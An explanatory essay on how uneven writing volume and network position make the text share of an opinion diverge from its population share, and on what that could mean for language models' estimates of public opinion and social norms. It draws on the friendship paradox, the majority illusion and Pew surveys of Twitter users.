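# How text by prolific and well-connected authors skews language models' estimates of majority opinion and social norms

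## What the text says and what people think

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn grammar and facts from text that people have written. That text also shapes the models' estimates of what people believe, do and disapprove of. Users rely on those estimates when they ask whether most people tip for takeaway food, and also when they ask for help with a letter to a neighbour without mentioning public opinion. But a small, active and well-connected minority writes much of the text on public questions, and a model trained mainly on that minority's writing could misjudge what most people believe and approve of.

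Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 200 think dogs should run off the leash in the park and 800 think they shouldn't. The population share of a view is the fraction of people in a named population who hold it, so the population share in favour is 20%. Suppose also that the supporters care a great deal and each post about it ten times a year on the town's online forum, while the opponents each post once. After a year, the forum holds 2,000 posts in favour and 800 against. The text share of a view is the fraction of the relevant text that expresses it, so the text share in favour is 71%. A newcomer who read every post would wrongly conclude that most adults in the town were in favour, even though nobody lied and no moderator deleted anything.

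The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Write P for the population share, T for the text share, and r for the amount the average supporter writes divided by the amount the average opponent writes. Then

$$\frac{T}{1-T} = r \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

In the town, the population odds are 0.25 and r is 10, so the forum has 2.5 posts in favour for each one against. The minority view becomes the majority of the text once r passes 4. When r is 1, the two shares match, even if a handful of residents write nearly everything, as long as those residents split 20 to 80 like everyone else. (With so few writers, that split would be partly luck.) The text therefore tilts towards one side when how much people write is related to what they think, and uneven output alone is not enough to tilt it.

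Pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ, requires knowing which of the two shares a model has learned.

### Training counts tokens

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they assemble a very large body of documents, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then repeatedly adjust the model so that it better predicts each token from the tokens before it. In post-training, they shape how the model answers, for instance with sample conversations and with comparisons between better and worse replies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of fully open models. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then trained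 them to handle long documents, and finally post-trained them.

Training tries to reduce a sum that has one term for each token the model has to predict. A resident who writes ten posts therefore contributes about ten times as many terms as a resident who writes one post of the same length, and the sum doesn't record that one person wrote all ten. Developers remove duplicates, but ten differently worded posts still count as ten documents. Usernames sometimes remain in the text, so a model could in principle learn that the posts share an author, but ordinary pretraining doesn't specifically train it to count that author only once.

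Developers can also change the weight of a source by repeating it. The data tables in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) list each source's raw tokens, number of training passes, and resulting percentage of the mix. Sources with zero passes are ones the developers considered and left out. If they ran the town forum through training three times and the council's minutes once, each token from the forum would count three times as much, regardless of how many residents had posted there.

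Public documentation uses the same units. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited what developers disclose about pretraining, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Developers meet the criterion on data size by reporting bytes, words, tokens, images or frames, and the one on languages by reporting proportions of documents. None of the 24 covers how many people wrote the text, so a developer could meet them all and outsiders still couldn't tell whether a given set of opinions came from a thousand people or a million.

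### Connections, output and norms

The people who write the most are not necessarily those with the most connections. Network researchers describe a social network as nodes (people or websites) joined by links, and *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) defines a node's degree as the number of links attached to it. Where links run one way, as when one account follows another or one website links to another, in-degree counts the links coming in, such as followers, and out-degree counts the links going out. High-degree people appear in many other people's circles, which is why people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This result is called the friendship paradox.

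Activity is the amount of text a person produces, and degree is the number of connections they have. Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal*, distinguishes the two in an argument about social media feeds. A few users write most of the posts, and a few users have most of the connections. Shalizi expected activity and degree to go together but had no figures available, and the argument needed only the weaker assumption that heavy writers are not less connected than others. Because people who write a lot also tend to have unusual preoccupations, Shalizi argued, feeds will reflect a small number of unusual people even if the platform's owners never interfere. Shalizi allowed one exception, that everyone else might be indifferent to what heavy writers write about, but did not find it plausible.

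Shalizi multiplies posts by followers, which makes sense for a feed because the product approximates how often people see a user's posts. In a training corpus, each post that gets in is one document, however many followers its author has. Activity therefore affects the corpus directly, while degree affects it only indirectly. A crawler (the program that collects web pages) may find well-linked sites more easily, a filter may prefer pages that others link to, or readers may quote and copy the people they see. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) discusses the first of these routes. It argues that a crawl is less likely to find the blogs of a community of older people who write against age discrimination than blogs with more incoming and outgoing links.

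A sample is degree-biased if people with more connections are more likely to be included. The term also loosely covers samples in which more active people are more likely to be included. This looser use is harmless as long as readers remember that correcting for follower counts does not correct for some people posting more than others.

Models may misjudge what is normal as well as what people think, and they give advice about both. "Normal" can mean what most people in a group do, which is the descriptive norm, or what most of them approve of, which is the injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* and noted that people easily confuse the two, because what is approved is often also what is typically done. In one experiment, they separated the two norms by scattering handbills, candy wrappers and paper cups around a parking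 garage. This changed what people appeared to do there without changing the general disapproval of littering.

In another experiment, the researchers placed between zero and sixteen handbills along a path in an amusement park. Sixteen handbills look like the work of sixteen litterers, but one person could have dropped them all, and in this case the researchers themselves had put them there. Similarly, forum posts show that somebody holds a view or follows a practice, but not how many people do.

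People also make this sort of mistake about one another, and when they share a mistaken belief about what others privately think, it is called pluralistic ignorance. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs a well-known case, the surveys that Prentice and Miller published in 1993 about drinking among Princeton undergraduates. Students rated their own comfort with campus drinking lower than the average student's. The town could end up in a similar state if opponents of loose dogs read the forum and concluded that they were outnumbered. Some of them might then write "I know I'm in the minority here", which would add a sincere but false statement about the majority to a corpus that already has a surplus of posts in favour of loose dogs.

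### Three questions that look alike

Researchers who study language models and public opinion have asked the models three different questions, and a result on one is easy to mistake for a result on another.

One approach is to ask a model for its own answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether dogs should run off the leash. The researcher can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls these probabilities the behaviour distribution, since they govern what the model would output. The researcher can also collect many answers and tally them. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), models produced free-text interview answers without seeing the options, and another model sorted the answers into categories. Both procedures produce percentages that look like poll results but describe the model's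 own answers, not its estimate of what other people think. These percentages have no correct value unless one first decides that a model ought to answer as the population would.

A researcher can instead ask the model to estimate what percentage of the town's residents want dogs off the leash. The model then writes out the figures itself, and Liu and colleagues call the result the knowledge distribution. This estimate does have a correct value, 20% in the town, and a survey can check it as long as the question names the population. "Most people" might mean residents, dog owners or forum users, and the percentage can differ between these groups.

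The remaining question is how much support residents think there is for letting dogs off the leash. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked models a similar question about 125 countries. The models had to predict people's guesses, on a scale from no one to everyone, of how many of their compatriots are willing to give money for climate action. Psychologists call a person's own view a first-order belief and a belief about the views of others a second-order belief. Suppose the average resident, misled by the forum, guesses that half the town favours loose dogs. Then 50% is the right answer about second-order beliefs, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points as an estimate of actual support.

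Some designs fall between these questions. A researcher may tell the model to answer as a typical resident would, which Liu and colleagues call persona steering. The model still gives an answer rather than a percentage, but it has to draw on some idea of what residents are like. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation, in which individual answers are combined into a distribution, from estimation, in which the model predicts the distribution directly. They attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to treating the two as one task.

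The concern about misjudged majorities is mainly about a model's estimate of what people think, rather than the position it takes. A model that argues for letting dogs run loose may still estimate correctly that most of the town opposes it. Even a model that declines to take sides may be badly wrong about how many people hold each view.

### Four links from writer to answer

The suspicion that web text gives models a skewed picture of people is several years old. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that participation online, crawling and filtering each favour the views of those who already dominate. The same year Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warned that models assign higher likelihood to accounts that are more prominent in the training data, whether or not those accounts are correct. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose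 Language Counts as High Quality?*, pointed out that the usual training sources draw on a small and biased sample of the population, and that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia. Put together and applied to public opinion, these concerns form a chain of four links:

1. Active and well-connected people differ in their views from everyone else.
2. Their text dominates the corpus.
3. The model learns the text shares.
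4. The model reports the text shares as population shares.

In the town, supporters of loose dogs write more than opponents, and their posts make up 71% of the forum. A model trained on the forum learns that proportion, and a user who asks it what residents think gets the answer that about 70% of them are in favour.

Each link in the chain can fail on its own. People who post constantly may not differ in their views on a given topic from people who never post. Constant posters about bread, for example, may have the same opinion of street parking as everyone else. The difference may also run the other way. If the opponents instead wrote ten times as much, supporters would still be a fifth of the town but would write only about 2% of the posts. The chain therefore does not predict that models always inflate minority views. Shalizi expected the obsessions of unusual people to dominate, while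 Bender and colleagues expected the outlook of socially powerful groups to dominate, with white supremacist and misogynistic views overrepresented relative to their prevalence in the population. Which of them is right may well vary by topic.

The second link fails if the heavy writers' text never reaches training. They may post in private groups or on sites that block crawlers, or developers may leave their forum out and train on a set of reference books several times. The third link can fail because a corpus contains more than raw expressions of opinion. A news article of a few hundred tokens that reports a survey of the town could influence a model's estimate more than 2,000 posts do. A model may also learn who tends to say what, and so associate enthusiasm for loose dogs with forum regulars rather than with residents in general.

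Finally, a model may learn how often each opinion appears in its training text without its answers reflecting those frequencies. Post-training may have taught it to rely on surveys where it can, to account for forums attracting enthusiasts, or to avoid giving figures.

The model's final percentage is therefore poor evidence about any single link. A model trained on the forum might answer 70% for the town, but so might one trained without it, based on a general estimate that most people like dogs. A model trained on a badly lopsided corpus might still answer 20% if the corpus happened to include the council's own survey.

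## Why well-connected people are overcounted

The newcomer got the wrong impression from the forum because supporters of loose dogs wrote more than opponents did. The friendship paradox produces a similar error in networks where nobody writes anything. The sociologist Scott Feld worked out the size of that error in 1991, and his algebra applies to text almost unchanged.

### The person at the end of a link

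Suppose a café owner knows four customers who don't know one another. The owner has four links, or degree 4, and each customer has degree 1, so the mean degree is 8/5, or 1.6. The owner is only one of the five people but is at one end of every link, so choosing a random link and then one of its ends at random selects the owner half the time. The mean degree of a person chosen this way is 2.5.

For the general formula, write k<sub>i</sub> for the degree of person i, and μ and σ² for the mean and variance of everyone's degrees. Someone with degree k<sub>i</sub> sits at k<sub>i</sub> link ends, so a random link end lands on them with probability k<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all degrees. Multiplying each degree by its probability and adding up gives the sum of the squared degrees divided by the sum of the degrees. The mean of the squares equals μ² + σ², so

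$$\frac{\sum_i k_i^2}{\sum_i k_i} = \frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\mu} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the café the variance is 1.44, and 1.6 + 1.44/1.6 is 2.5 again. The excess is zero only if everyone has the same degree. It grows as degrees become more unequal and, for a given variance, is larger in sparse networks. Lee and Jo report that the 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011 had an average of 190 friends, while the person at the end of a random friendship had an average of 635. By Feld's formula, the standard deviation must have been about 290 friends, well above the mean.

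"Your friends have more friends than you do" can also refer to a different average, in which we take the mean degree of each person's friends and then average those means over everyone. In the café, each customer's only friend has degree 4, while the owner's friends have a mean degree of 1, so the result is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1)/5, or 3.4. This differs from 2.5 because each person counts once, however many links they have.

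The average over links depends only on the list of degrees, while the average over people also depends on who knows whom. In a network made up of a group of three mutual friends and a separate group of five, the mean degree is 3.25 and the average over links is 3.54. But each person has as many friends as each of their friends does, so the average over people is 3.25. Lee and Jo cite three separate proofs that the average over people never falls below the mean degree either.

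Neither average shows how many people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. In the school network that Feld analysed, this was true of 80 of the 146 girls, while 41 had more friends than their friends' average. On Facebook, 92.7% of users had fewer.

This kind of overcounting can happen without a network. Lerman (2024), in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*, compares it to class sizes. If a college runs one class of 90 and nine classes of 10, the mean class has 18 students, but the average student sits in a class of 50, since half of the students are in the big one. Prolific authors are overcounted in the same way, because each has written many texts.

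### From friends to opinions

Feld's formula is about degree, but the same steps work for any trait and any source of unequal counting. Let w<sub>i</sub> be the weight of person i, which could be their number of friends or the number of texts they write. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if they hold some view and 0 if they don't. The population share P is the plain mean of x. The share in the weighted sample, T, is the sum of w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of w<sub>i</sub>, which is the same as the mean of wx divided by the mean of w. By the definition of covariance, the mean of wx equals the mean of w times the mean of x, plus their covariance. Therefore

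$$T = P + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,x)}{\bar{w}}$$

where w̄ is the mean weight. When the weight is degree, this is the generalised friendship paradox. Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman, who develop the theory in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020), give the examples of friends who are richer, smarter or more attractive than you are. The original paradox, as a statement about averages, occurs in all networks. The generalised one depends on the trait being correlated with degree. If the two are uncorrelated, the weighted sample gives the right answer however unequal the weights are, and if the correlation is negative, the sample understates the trait.

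When the weight is the number of texts, T is the text share. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, 100 might write 36 texts each and the other 900 one each, with every text expressing its author's view.

| | People | Texts each | All texts | People holding the view | Texts expressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy writers | 100 | 36 | 3,600 | 70 | 2,520 |
| Light writers | 900 | 1 | 900 | 180 | 180 |
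| Everyone | 1,000 | 4.5 on average | 4,500 | 250 | 2,700 |

The population share is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%, and the text share is 2,700 out of 4,500, or 60%. The formula gives the same gap. The mean of wx is 2.7 and the product of the separate means is 4.5 × 0.25, or 1.125, so the covariance is 1.575. Dividing by 4.5 gives 0.35, the difference of 35 percentage points between the two shares. The odds formula for the town also gives the same answer, since the average supporter writes 10.8 texts and the average opponent writes 2.4.

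The correlation between output and opinion here is only about 0.35. It produces such a large error because output is so uneven. One can see this by writing the covariance as a product:

$$T - P = \rho \times \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}} \times \sigma_x$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the weights and the trait, and σ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>x</sub> are their standard deviations. In the example, σ<sub>w</sub> is 10.5, more than twice the mean weight. If the heavy writers wrote six texts each instead of 36, and everyone's views stayed the same, the text share would be 40%.

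Who holds the view matters just as much, because uneven output alone doesn't skew the text, as in the town example. If 25 of the heavy writers and 225 of the light writers held the view, its share of the text would be 25%, the same as its share of the population. If 10 heavy writers and 240 light writers held it, its share of the text would be 13%, although its share of the population would still be 25%.

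In any real group, the covariance would be exactly zero only by coincidence. If we assigned the view at random to 250 of the 1,000 people, its share of the text would typically differ from 25% by about three percentage points. Chance variation of that size can't explain a gap of 35 points.

Evidence on real correlations is mixed, and some striking figures are easy to misread. Lee and Jo describe a study that scored the happiness of 39,110 Twitter users from the wording of their tweets. About 59% scored lower than their friends did on average, compared with 50% after the researchers shuffled the scores among users. A study of the blogging site LiveJournal found 55% for positive posting, again compared with 50%. These effects are real but small, and they concern tone rather than opinion.

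A much larger figure comes from Twitter in 2009, where 88% of users were less active than the average of the accounts they followed. But that doesn't by itself show that active people are better connected. If a few accounts post enormously, the mean of several accounts will usually exceed a single account's output, whoever follows whom. When the same researchers later shuffled such traits among Twitter users, the gap between users and the mean of the accounts they followed remained. The gap with the median, which a few extreme accounts can't pull up, mostly disappeared. Lerman calls the median version, in which most of a user's friends are more active than the user, the strong friendship paradox. Because it depended on which accounts had which traits, it is better evidence than the 88% that activity and position in the network go together.

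### When a minority looks like a majority

Suppose only the café owner thinks dogs should run loose. The population share is 20%, but weighting people by degree gives 50%, because the owner is at half of the link ends. Each of the four customers knows only the owner, so four of the five people see unanimous support for the view among the people they know.

*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) gave this effect its name. The majority illusion occurs when a minority view or trait appears to be the majority among many people's contacts. The paper's simplest illustration is a network of 14 people, three of whom have some trait. If those three are well-placed, each of the other 11 finds the trait in at least half of their contacts, but if three different people in the same network have it instead, none of the remaining 11 do.

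The illusion depends on how many people see the trait in more than half of their contacts, which can't be worked out from an average. To estimate that number, Lerman and colleagues first calculated the chance that a contact of a person with a given degree has the trait, then the chance that more than half of that person's contacts have it. People with few contacts are the easiest to mislead. If each contact has the trait with probability 0.3, someone with one contact sees a majority with the trait 30% of the time, compared with 22% for someone with three contacts and 8% for someone with eleven.

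This helps to explain why the illusion in their simulations was stronger when the trait was more closely correlated with degree and when a few people had far more connections than the rest. It was also stronger when well-connected people tended to link to poorly connected ones, a pattern network researchers call disassortative, because people with only one or two contacts are then especially likely to have a hub among them. In networks of 10,000 nodes with very unequal degrees, between 60% and 80% of nodes could have a majority of neighbors with the trait when only 5% of all nodes had it.

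Lerman and colleagues also used three real networks: physicists who had written papers together, users of the news-sharing site Digg who followed each other, and political blogs that linked to one another. The effect was largest among the blogs, the only disassortative network of the three. When 20% of the blogs had a trait, as many as 60% to 70% could have a majority of neighbours with it. But the researchers assigned the trait to nodes artificially, then swapped it between nodes until it was as strongly correlated with degree as they wanted. The result therefore shows how large the illusion could be among political blogs, but not how large it was for any opinion the blogs actually held.

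How special do the conditions have to be? Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, studied what happens as networks grow without limit. They asked how likely it is that more than half of all people see the wrong majority. Suppose first that each person's opinion is independent of their degree and that the population isn't evenly split. Then the probability goes to zero, provided that most pairs of people are more than two steps apart. (The café fails this condition. If everyone knows only the owner, everyone sees the owner's opinion, whatever decided it.)

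The researchers also considered what happens when well-connected people are more likely to hold the view. Under the rule they examined, the probability of an illusion still went to zero in a network where every pair of people has the same chance of being linked. It went to one in a model where people have locations and very unequal popularity, and popular people connect over long distances. In that case, everyone with more than ten connections held the view and nobody else did. The model's distribution of connections is extremely unequal, since people with ten times as many expected connections are only about ten times rarer. Venema-Los and colleagues describe their choice of parameters as "rather arbitrary". The proof therefore shows that near-certain illusions are possible in networks with realistic features, but not that they are common.

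Some people can still be misled when these results give a probability of zero, because the theorem only rules out misleading more than half of a large population. For example, when a quarter of people hold a view at random, about 16% of those with three contacts will find that at least two of the three hold it.

People's choice of contacts also affects how large they think a group is. Lee and Jo describe simulations in which members of a majority and a minority preferred contacts from their own group. The stronger that preference, the more the minority overestimated its own size, and the less likely the majority was to overestimate the minority. Surveys of about 100 people each in Germany, South Korea and the United States, on traits such as smoking and attending worship, showed the same pattern. A minority can therefore appear large to its own members and small to everyone else, and a single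 figure for the whole network would hide this difference.

### What Twitter users could see

In *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019) measured the distortion in naturally occurring behaviour, the use of hashtags on Twitter. What a Twitter user sees depends on the accounts they follow, and an account's reach depends on its number of followers.

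The researchers started from 100 users who had discussed California ballot initiatives in 2012, and added accounts that those users followed until they had 5,599 "seed" users. They then identified every account the seed users followed, which brought the total to more than 600,000, and collected the posts of all these accounts from June to November 2014. Feld's effect was clear among the seed users. On average, a seed user had 124 followers within the group, but the followed account in a randomly chosen link had 367.

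For each hashtag, Alipourfard and colleagues compared actual use with two versions of apparent use. Actual use, or global prevalence, is the fraction of people who used the hashtag at all. For global perception bias, they picked a random follow link and took the chance that the followed account had used the hashtag. Subtracting the actual prevalence gives the covariance formula once more, with an account's followers as its weight:

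$$B_{\text{global}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{followers},\, x)}{\text{mean followers}}$$

To measure local perception bias, they calculated what fraction of the accounts each user followed had used the hashtag, averaged these fractions over users, and subtracted the prevalence. This average counts each user once. Each account makes up a tenth of what a follower sees if that person follows only ten accounts, and a thousandth if they follow a thousand. The researchers call this fraction the follower's attention.

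Local bias also fits the covariance formula, but with a different weight. Each follower contributes one divided by the number of accounts they follow, and an account's weight is the sum of its followers' contributions. If each friendship in the café counts as following in both directions, the owner's weight is 4, because each customer follows only the owner, and each customer's weight is a quarter. If only the owner holds the view, the global figure is 50% and the local figure is 80%.

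Both kinds of bias are positive, and the local bias is larger, when popular accounts are more likely to use a hashtag and the people who follow its users tend to follow few others. The two biases can also point in opposite directions. Lee and Jo describe a study of how far students' friends shared their gender in friendship networks at 100 American colleges and universities. In nine of the networks, the average over links exceeded the population average but the average over each person's friends did not.

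The Twitter analysis covered 1,153 hashtags, each used by more than 1,000 people. Local bias was positive for 865 of them, or 75%. It was largest for #ferguson, which people used to discuss the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. About 3.1% of people had used it, compared with 12.1% of the accounts that the average user followed. Hashtags for the Ice Bucket Challenge, Ebola and net neutrality also looked more popular than they were.

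A quarter of the hashtags did not look more common than they were. Many people had used #oscars, but they had fewer followers than average, and their followers divided their attention among many accounts, so the hashtag looked rarer than it was. So did some tags that people use to ask for followers or retweets. About 2.1% of people had used #nyc, and it appeared about twice as common as that. Almost as many, 1.9%, had used #rt, but it appeared less than half as common as it was. Knowing that well-connected people are overrepresented therefore isn't enough to predict whether a particular topic will look more or less common than it is.

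The sample was far from representative of Twitter. It grew out of a group of politically active Californians, and Alipourfard and colleagues point out that they had no information about the seed users' followers outside the sample. They also calculated "perceived" popularity from who followed whom, without asking users how common they thought a hashtag was. A user who knew that their feed was full of journalists might have adjusted their estimate. Using #ferguson also doesn't show what a person thought about the events in Ferguson.

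### Whole corpora and a few retrieved pages

The two measures correspond quite well to two ways people's opinions can reach a language model, even though a model doesn't follow accounts. None of these network studies tested a language model, so the argument below rests on the mathematics.

Pretraining resembles the global case because all the documents go into one pool, but people are weighted by how much they write rather than by how many followers they have. If the model learned only how often each view appears, its error would be the covariance between how much people write and what they think, divided by the average amount they write.

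Pooling also removes an error that people make. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (Gehlot, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this error for opinions that run from −1 to +1. For each person, it takes the difference between the average opinion in their circle, including their own, and the average in the whole network. It then squares these differences and adds them up. In the paper's analysis, the total could not grow as large in better-connected networks, and it was more likely to be large in networks sharply divided into communities.

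A community whose members misjudge one another's opinions can still produce text with an accurate balance of opinion. If two equal camps, one at −1 and one at +1, have no links between them, everyone sees only their own side, and the gap between perceived and actual opinion is as large as it can be. But the two camps err in opposite directions, and a corpus with equal amounts of text from each would contain the two views in the correct proportions.

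Local perception bias better describes a model that searches the web and reads a few pages before it answers. The pages it retrieves are like the accounts that a user follows, and each question brings up a different small set. Averaged over many questions, a page counts for more if it appears often and in short lists of results, just as an account counts for more if it has many followers who each follow few accounts. Even if a corpus is balanced overall, the pages retrieved for a particular question could be badly lopsided.

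The majority illusion also recurs in small sets of texts. A model that drew five texts at random from the 4,500 in the example would find a majority in favour of the view 68% of the time, compared with about 10% if it asked five of the 1,000 people at random. Even if only 40% of the texts in a corpus favoured the view, a majority of five random texts would favour it in nearly a third of draws.

Search engines don't pick pages at random. A good one might return a survey of the town first, and the model would learn more from that survey than from the entire forum. A model might also weigh what it reads against what it learned in training. The calculation shows what happens if the model treats five pages as five ordinary residents.

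### How much the network itself adds

Some modelling work suggests that the arrangement of links is a minor part of the problem. Vilone and Polizzi (2023), in *Modelling Opinion Misperception and the Emergence of Silence in Online Social System*, simulated a network of 5,000 people, some with far more contacts than others. Most held one view, with varying conviction. A minority held the opposite view and always said so, and the researchers chose how many contacts these contrarians had. When asked for an opinion, people with weak conviction often repeated what most of their contacts were saying.

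On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 is the majority view, the average private belief in one scenario was about 0.67, but the average opinion people saw around them was slightly under 0.2. Most of that gap came from people declaring views they didn't hold. The network's contribution, the difference between what people saw around them and what everyone was declaring, was about 5%.

In a second model, people could also stay silent, and 55% to 60% of them did. The direct effect of the network was again small, but in the opposite direction. The declarations people saw around them were slightly closer to the truth than the average of all declarations.

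This seems hard to reconcile with a 5% minority that most people see as a majority, but the simulations were set up differently. Vilone and Polizzi capped each person's connections at about 70 and gave all the contrarians the same number, while people with the majority view could have more. Lerman and colleagues made the best-connected people more likely to have the minority trait. The network effect is probably large when the biggest hubs share a minority view and modest when they are divided. Neither simulation shows which situation is more common online.

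Silence and conformity affect a corpus differently. A person who stays silent has a weight of zero, so a majority that goes quiet produces the covariance that makes text share diverge from population share, even without hubs. A person who repeats a view they don't hold changes the content of the text. The covariance formula would then give the correct share of expressed opinion, but private opinion could differ.

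Data from the blogging site Tumblr also suggest that the bias comes from how much people share rather than how many connections they have. Lee and Jo describe a study of about 105,000 users who reblogged adult content. The majority illusion was rare in their follower network when the researchers looked only at who was connected to whom. The bias was strong when they also considered how much each person shared, and about 71% of users shared less of this content than the average for the accounts they followed. The second result is more relevant to language models because people are represented in a training corpus by their texts, not their followers.

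A sample that already favours well-connected people can also hide the friendship paradox. Roga (2026), in *Friendship paradox disappears under degree biased network sampling*, proved that if one picks people with probability proportional to their degree, their expected degree equals the expected average degree of their friends. A person with degree k appears as a friend k times, so adding up the degrees of everybody's friends gives the sum of the squared degrees. Dividing that by the sum of all degrees gives both the expected average degree of the friends and the expected degree of the person picked.

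In the café, such a sample starts from the owner half the time and from a customer half the time, so the starting person's mean degree is 2.5. The owner's friends each have degree 1, and a customer's only friend has degree 4, so the friends' mean degree is also 2.5. The paradox therefore doesn't appear in the sample, but the sample's mean degree is still higher than the group's actual mean of 1.6.

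The same cancellation happens with opinions. Suppose only the owner wants dogs off the leash. The degree-biased sample finds 50% support both among the people it starts from and among their friends, so the two figures match even though both are 30 points too high. A sample that gives everyone an equal chance of being picked would find 20% support among the people it starts from and 80% among their friends, and that disagreement would at least be a warning.

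Roga connects this to a program that moves through a network by following a random link at each step. After enough steps, its chance of being at any node is proportional to the node's degree, and the paradox no longer appears among the nodes it visits. Roga checked this with simulated walks on a random network, a karate club's friendships and a sample of Facebook, and in all three the average difference between a node and its neighbours shrank to zero. The proof covers only links that run both ways. Most web links run one way and real crawlers don't choose links at random, so the result applies to web crawls only loosely. But a developer who checked a crawl by comparing its pages with the pages they link to could find no difference even if the collection was heavily skewed. Detecting the skew would require recording how well linked each page is, or comparing the crawl with a sample that doesn't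 depend on links.

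## Who writes online and who stays silent

An opinion's share of online text differs from its share of the population only if how much people write is related to what they think. Posts are easy to count, but the writers' opinions are harder to determine, and people who never post leave nothing to count. The most useful studies therefore link people's survey answers to what they wrote. Many of these studies use Twitter (now X) and predate its 2022 change of ownership.

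### How few people do most of the writing

Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) draws on a survey of 2,548 American adults who used the site. For 917 of them, Pew could also see everything they tweeted between June and September 2021. The most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets. Pew found these people through a survey rather than through their tweets, so the figure accounts for users who wrote nothing. The median user in the other three quarters posted no tweets in a typical month.

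Much of this activity wasn't new writing. In *Comparing highly active and less active tweeters*, a chapter of the same report, Pew found that 49% of the top quarter's output was retweets, 33% was replies and 14% was original tweets. A developer who removed duplicates would discard many of the retweets, so the 97% is a better measure of who was active than of who would fill a training corpus.

In *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), Kim and Noh found a less extreme imbalance in news comments. They collected 260 million comments that about 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. On average, the most active tenth of commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the least active half wrote 15%. Kim and Noh treat these figures as a lower bound on the imbalance because the data exclude readers who never commented.

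The researchers compared news topics using two standard measures of inequality. One, the Palma index, divides the amount written by the top tenth of commenters by the amount written by the bottom 40%. Commenting was most unequal on political stories and more even on culture and technology. It was also more unequal on more popular stories, at least among each day's 30 most-read articles in a category. Inequality rose in the weeks before major political events such as the 2012 presidential election. A small group therefore dominated the comments most on the biggest political stories, where a reader might most want to know what the public thinks.

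Anyone who collects texts instead of people will mostly find heavy writers. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* compared accounts found by sampling political tweets with accounts found in other ways, including groups of voters. More than 65% of the accounts found through tweets had written over 100 political tweets in the data, compared with 12% or less in the other groups. A training corpus is also a collection of texts, so it should come mostly from heavy writers too.

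Models also learn from sources other than social media, but evidence about those sources is patchier. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia. Kim and Noh cite earlier studies of unequal participation in health support forums and open-source software projects, but say comprehensive research is scarce. They also note that the popular rule that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content has not been rigorously tested.

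Even with a precise count of news articles and blog posts per author, researchers would know little about whether prolific authors skew the balance of opinion. A reporter may write 200 articles a year because that is the job, and the articles may contain other people's opinions and none of the reporter's. Researchers would also need to know what the authors think, as Pew does in its studies of Twitter users.

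### Whether heavy writers think differently

Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that heavy and light tweeters barely differed on several political questions. It compared the most active tenth of 2,791 American users, who wrote about 80% of the tweets, with the rest. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 61% of the heavy tweeters and 60% of the others. In both groups, 64% said that black people are treated less fairly than white people. The groups differed by five points on whether immigrants strengthen the country and by seven on whether women still face obstacles that men don't.

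Pew also asked the general public, so we can separate the effect of who joins Twitter from the effect of who tweets a lot. The last column below, calculated from Pew's figures, gives heavy tweeters 80% of the weight and other users 20%. It assumes that opinion is unrelated to how much people tweet within each group.

| | All US adults | Twitter users | Twitter users, weighted by tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
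| Democrat or leans Democratic | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| Black people are treated less fairly than white people | 54% | 64% | 64% |
| Immigrants strengthen the country | 57% | 66% | 69% |
| Women face obstacles that men don't | 56% | 62% | 68% |

On the first three questions, most or all of the error comes from who is on the site. Heavy tweeting adds at most three points, even though a tenth of the users wrote four-fifths of the tweets. The question about women is the only one where heavy tweeting matters about as much as who is on the site.

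These comparisons may understate the problem, because the skew on a topic depends on who writes about that topic, and someone who tweets constantly may never mention immigration. *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), another Pew Research Center report, found a much larger tilt. People who strongly disapproved of President Trump were already a majority of American adults on Twitter, at 55%, but they wrote 72% of the tweets about national politics. By the odds formula, the average strong disapprover wrote roughly 2.1 times as many of these tweets as the average person in the rest of the sample.

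These tweets also overrepresented people with strong views. Strong approvers of Trump wrote 25% of the tweets, according to Slashdot's *Just 6% of US Adults On Twitter Account For 73% of Political Tweets*, a summary of the Pew report. Together, strong approvers and strong disapprovers wrote 97%, and everyone with a milder opinion or none wrote the other 3%. Among the prolific political tweeters, 55% called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of those who didn't tweet about politics. If the two extremes had written equal shares of the tweets, the average position might have been about right, but people in the middle would still have written very few of them.

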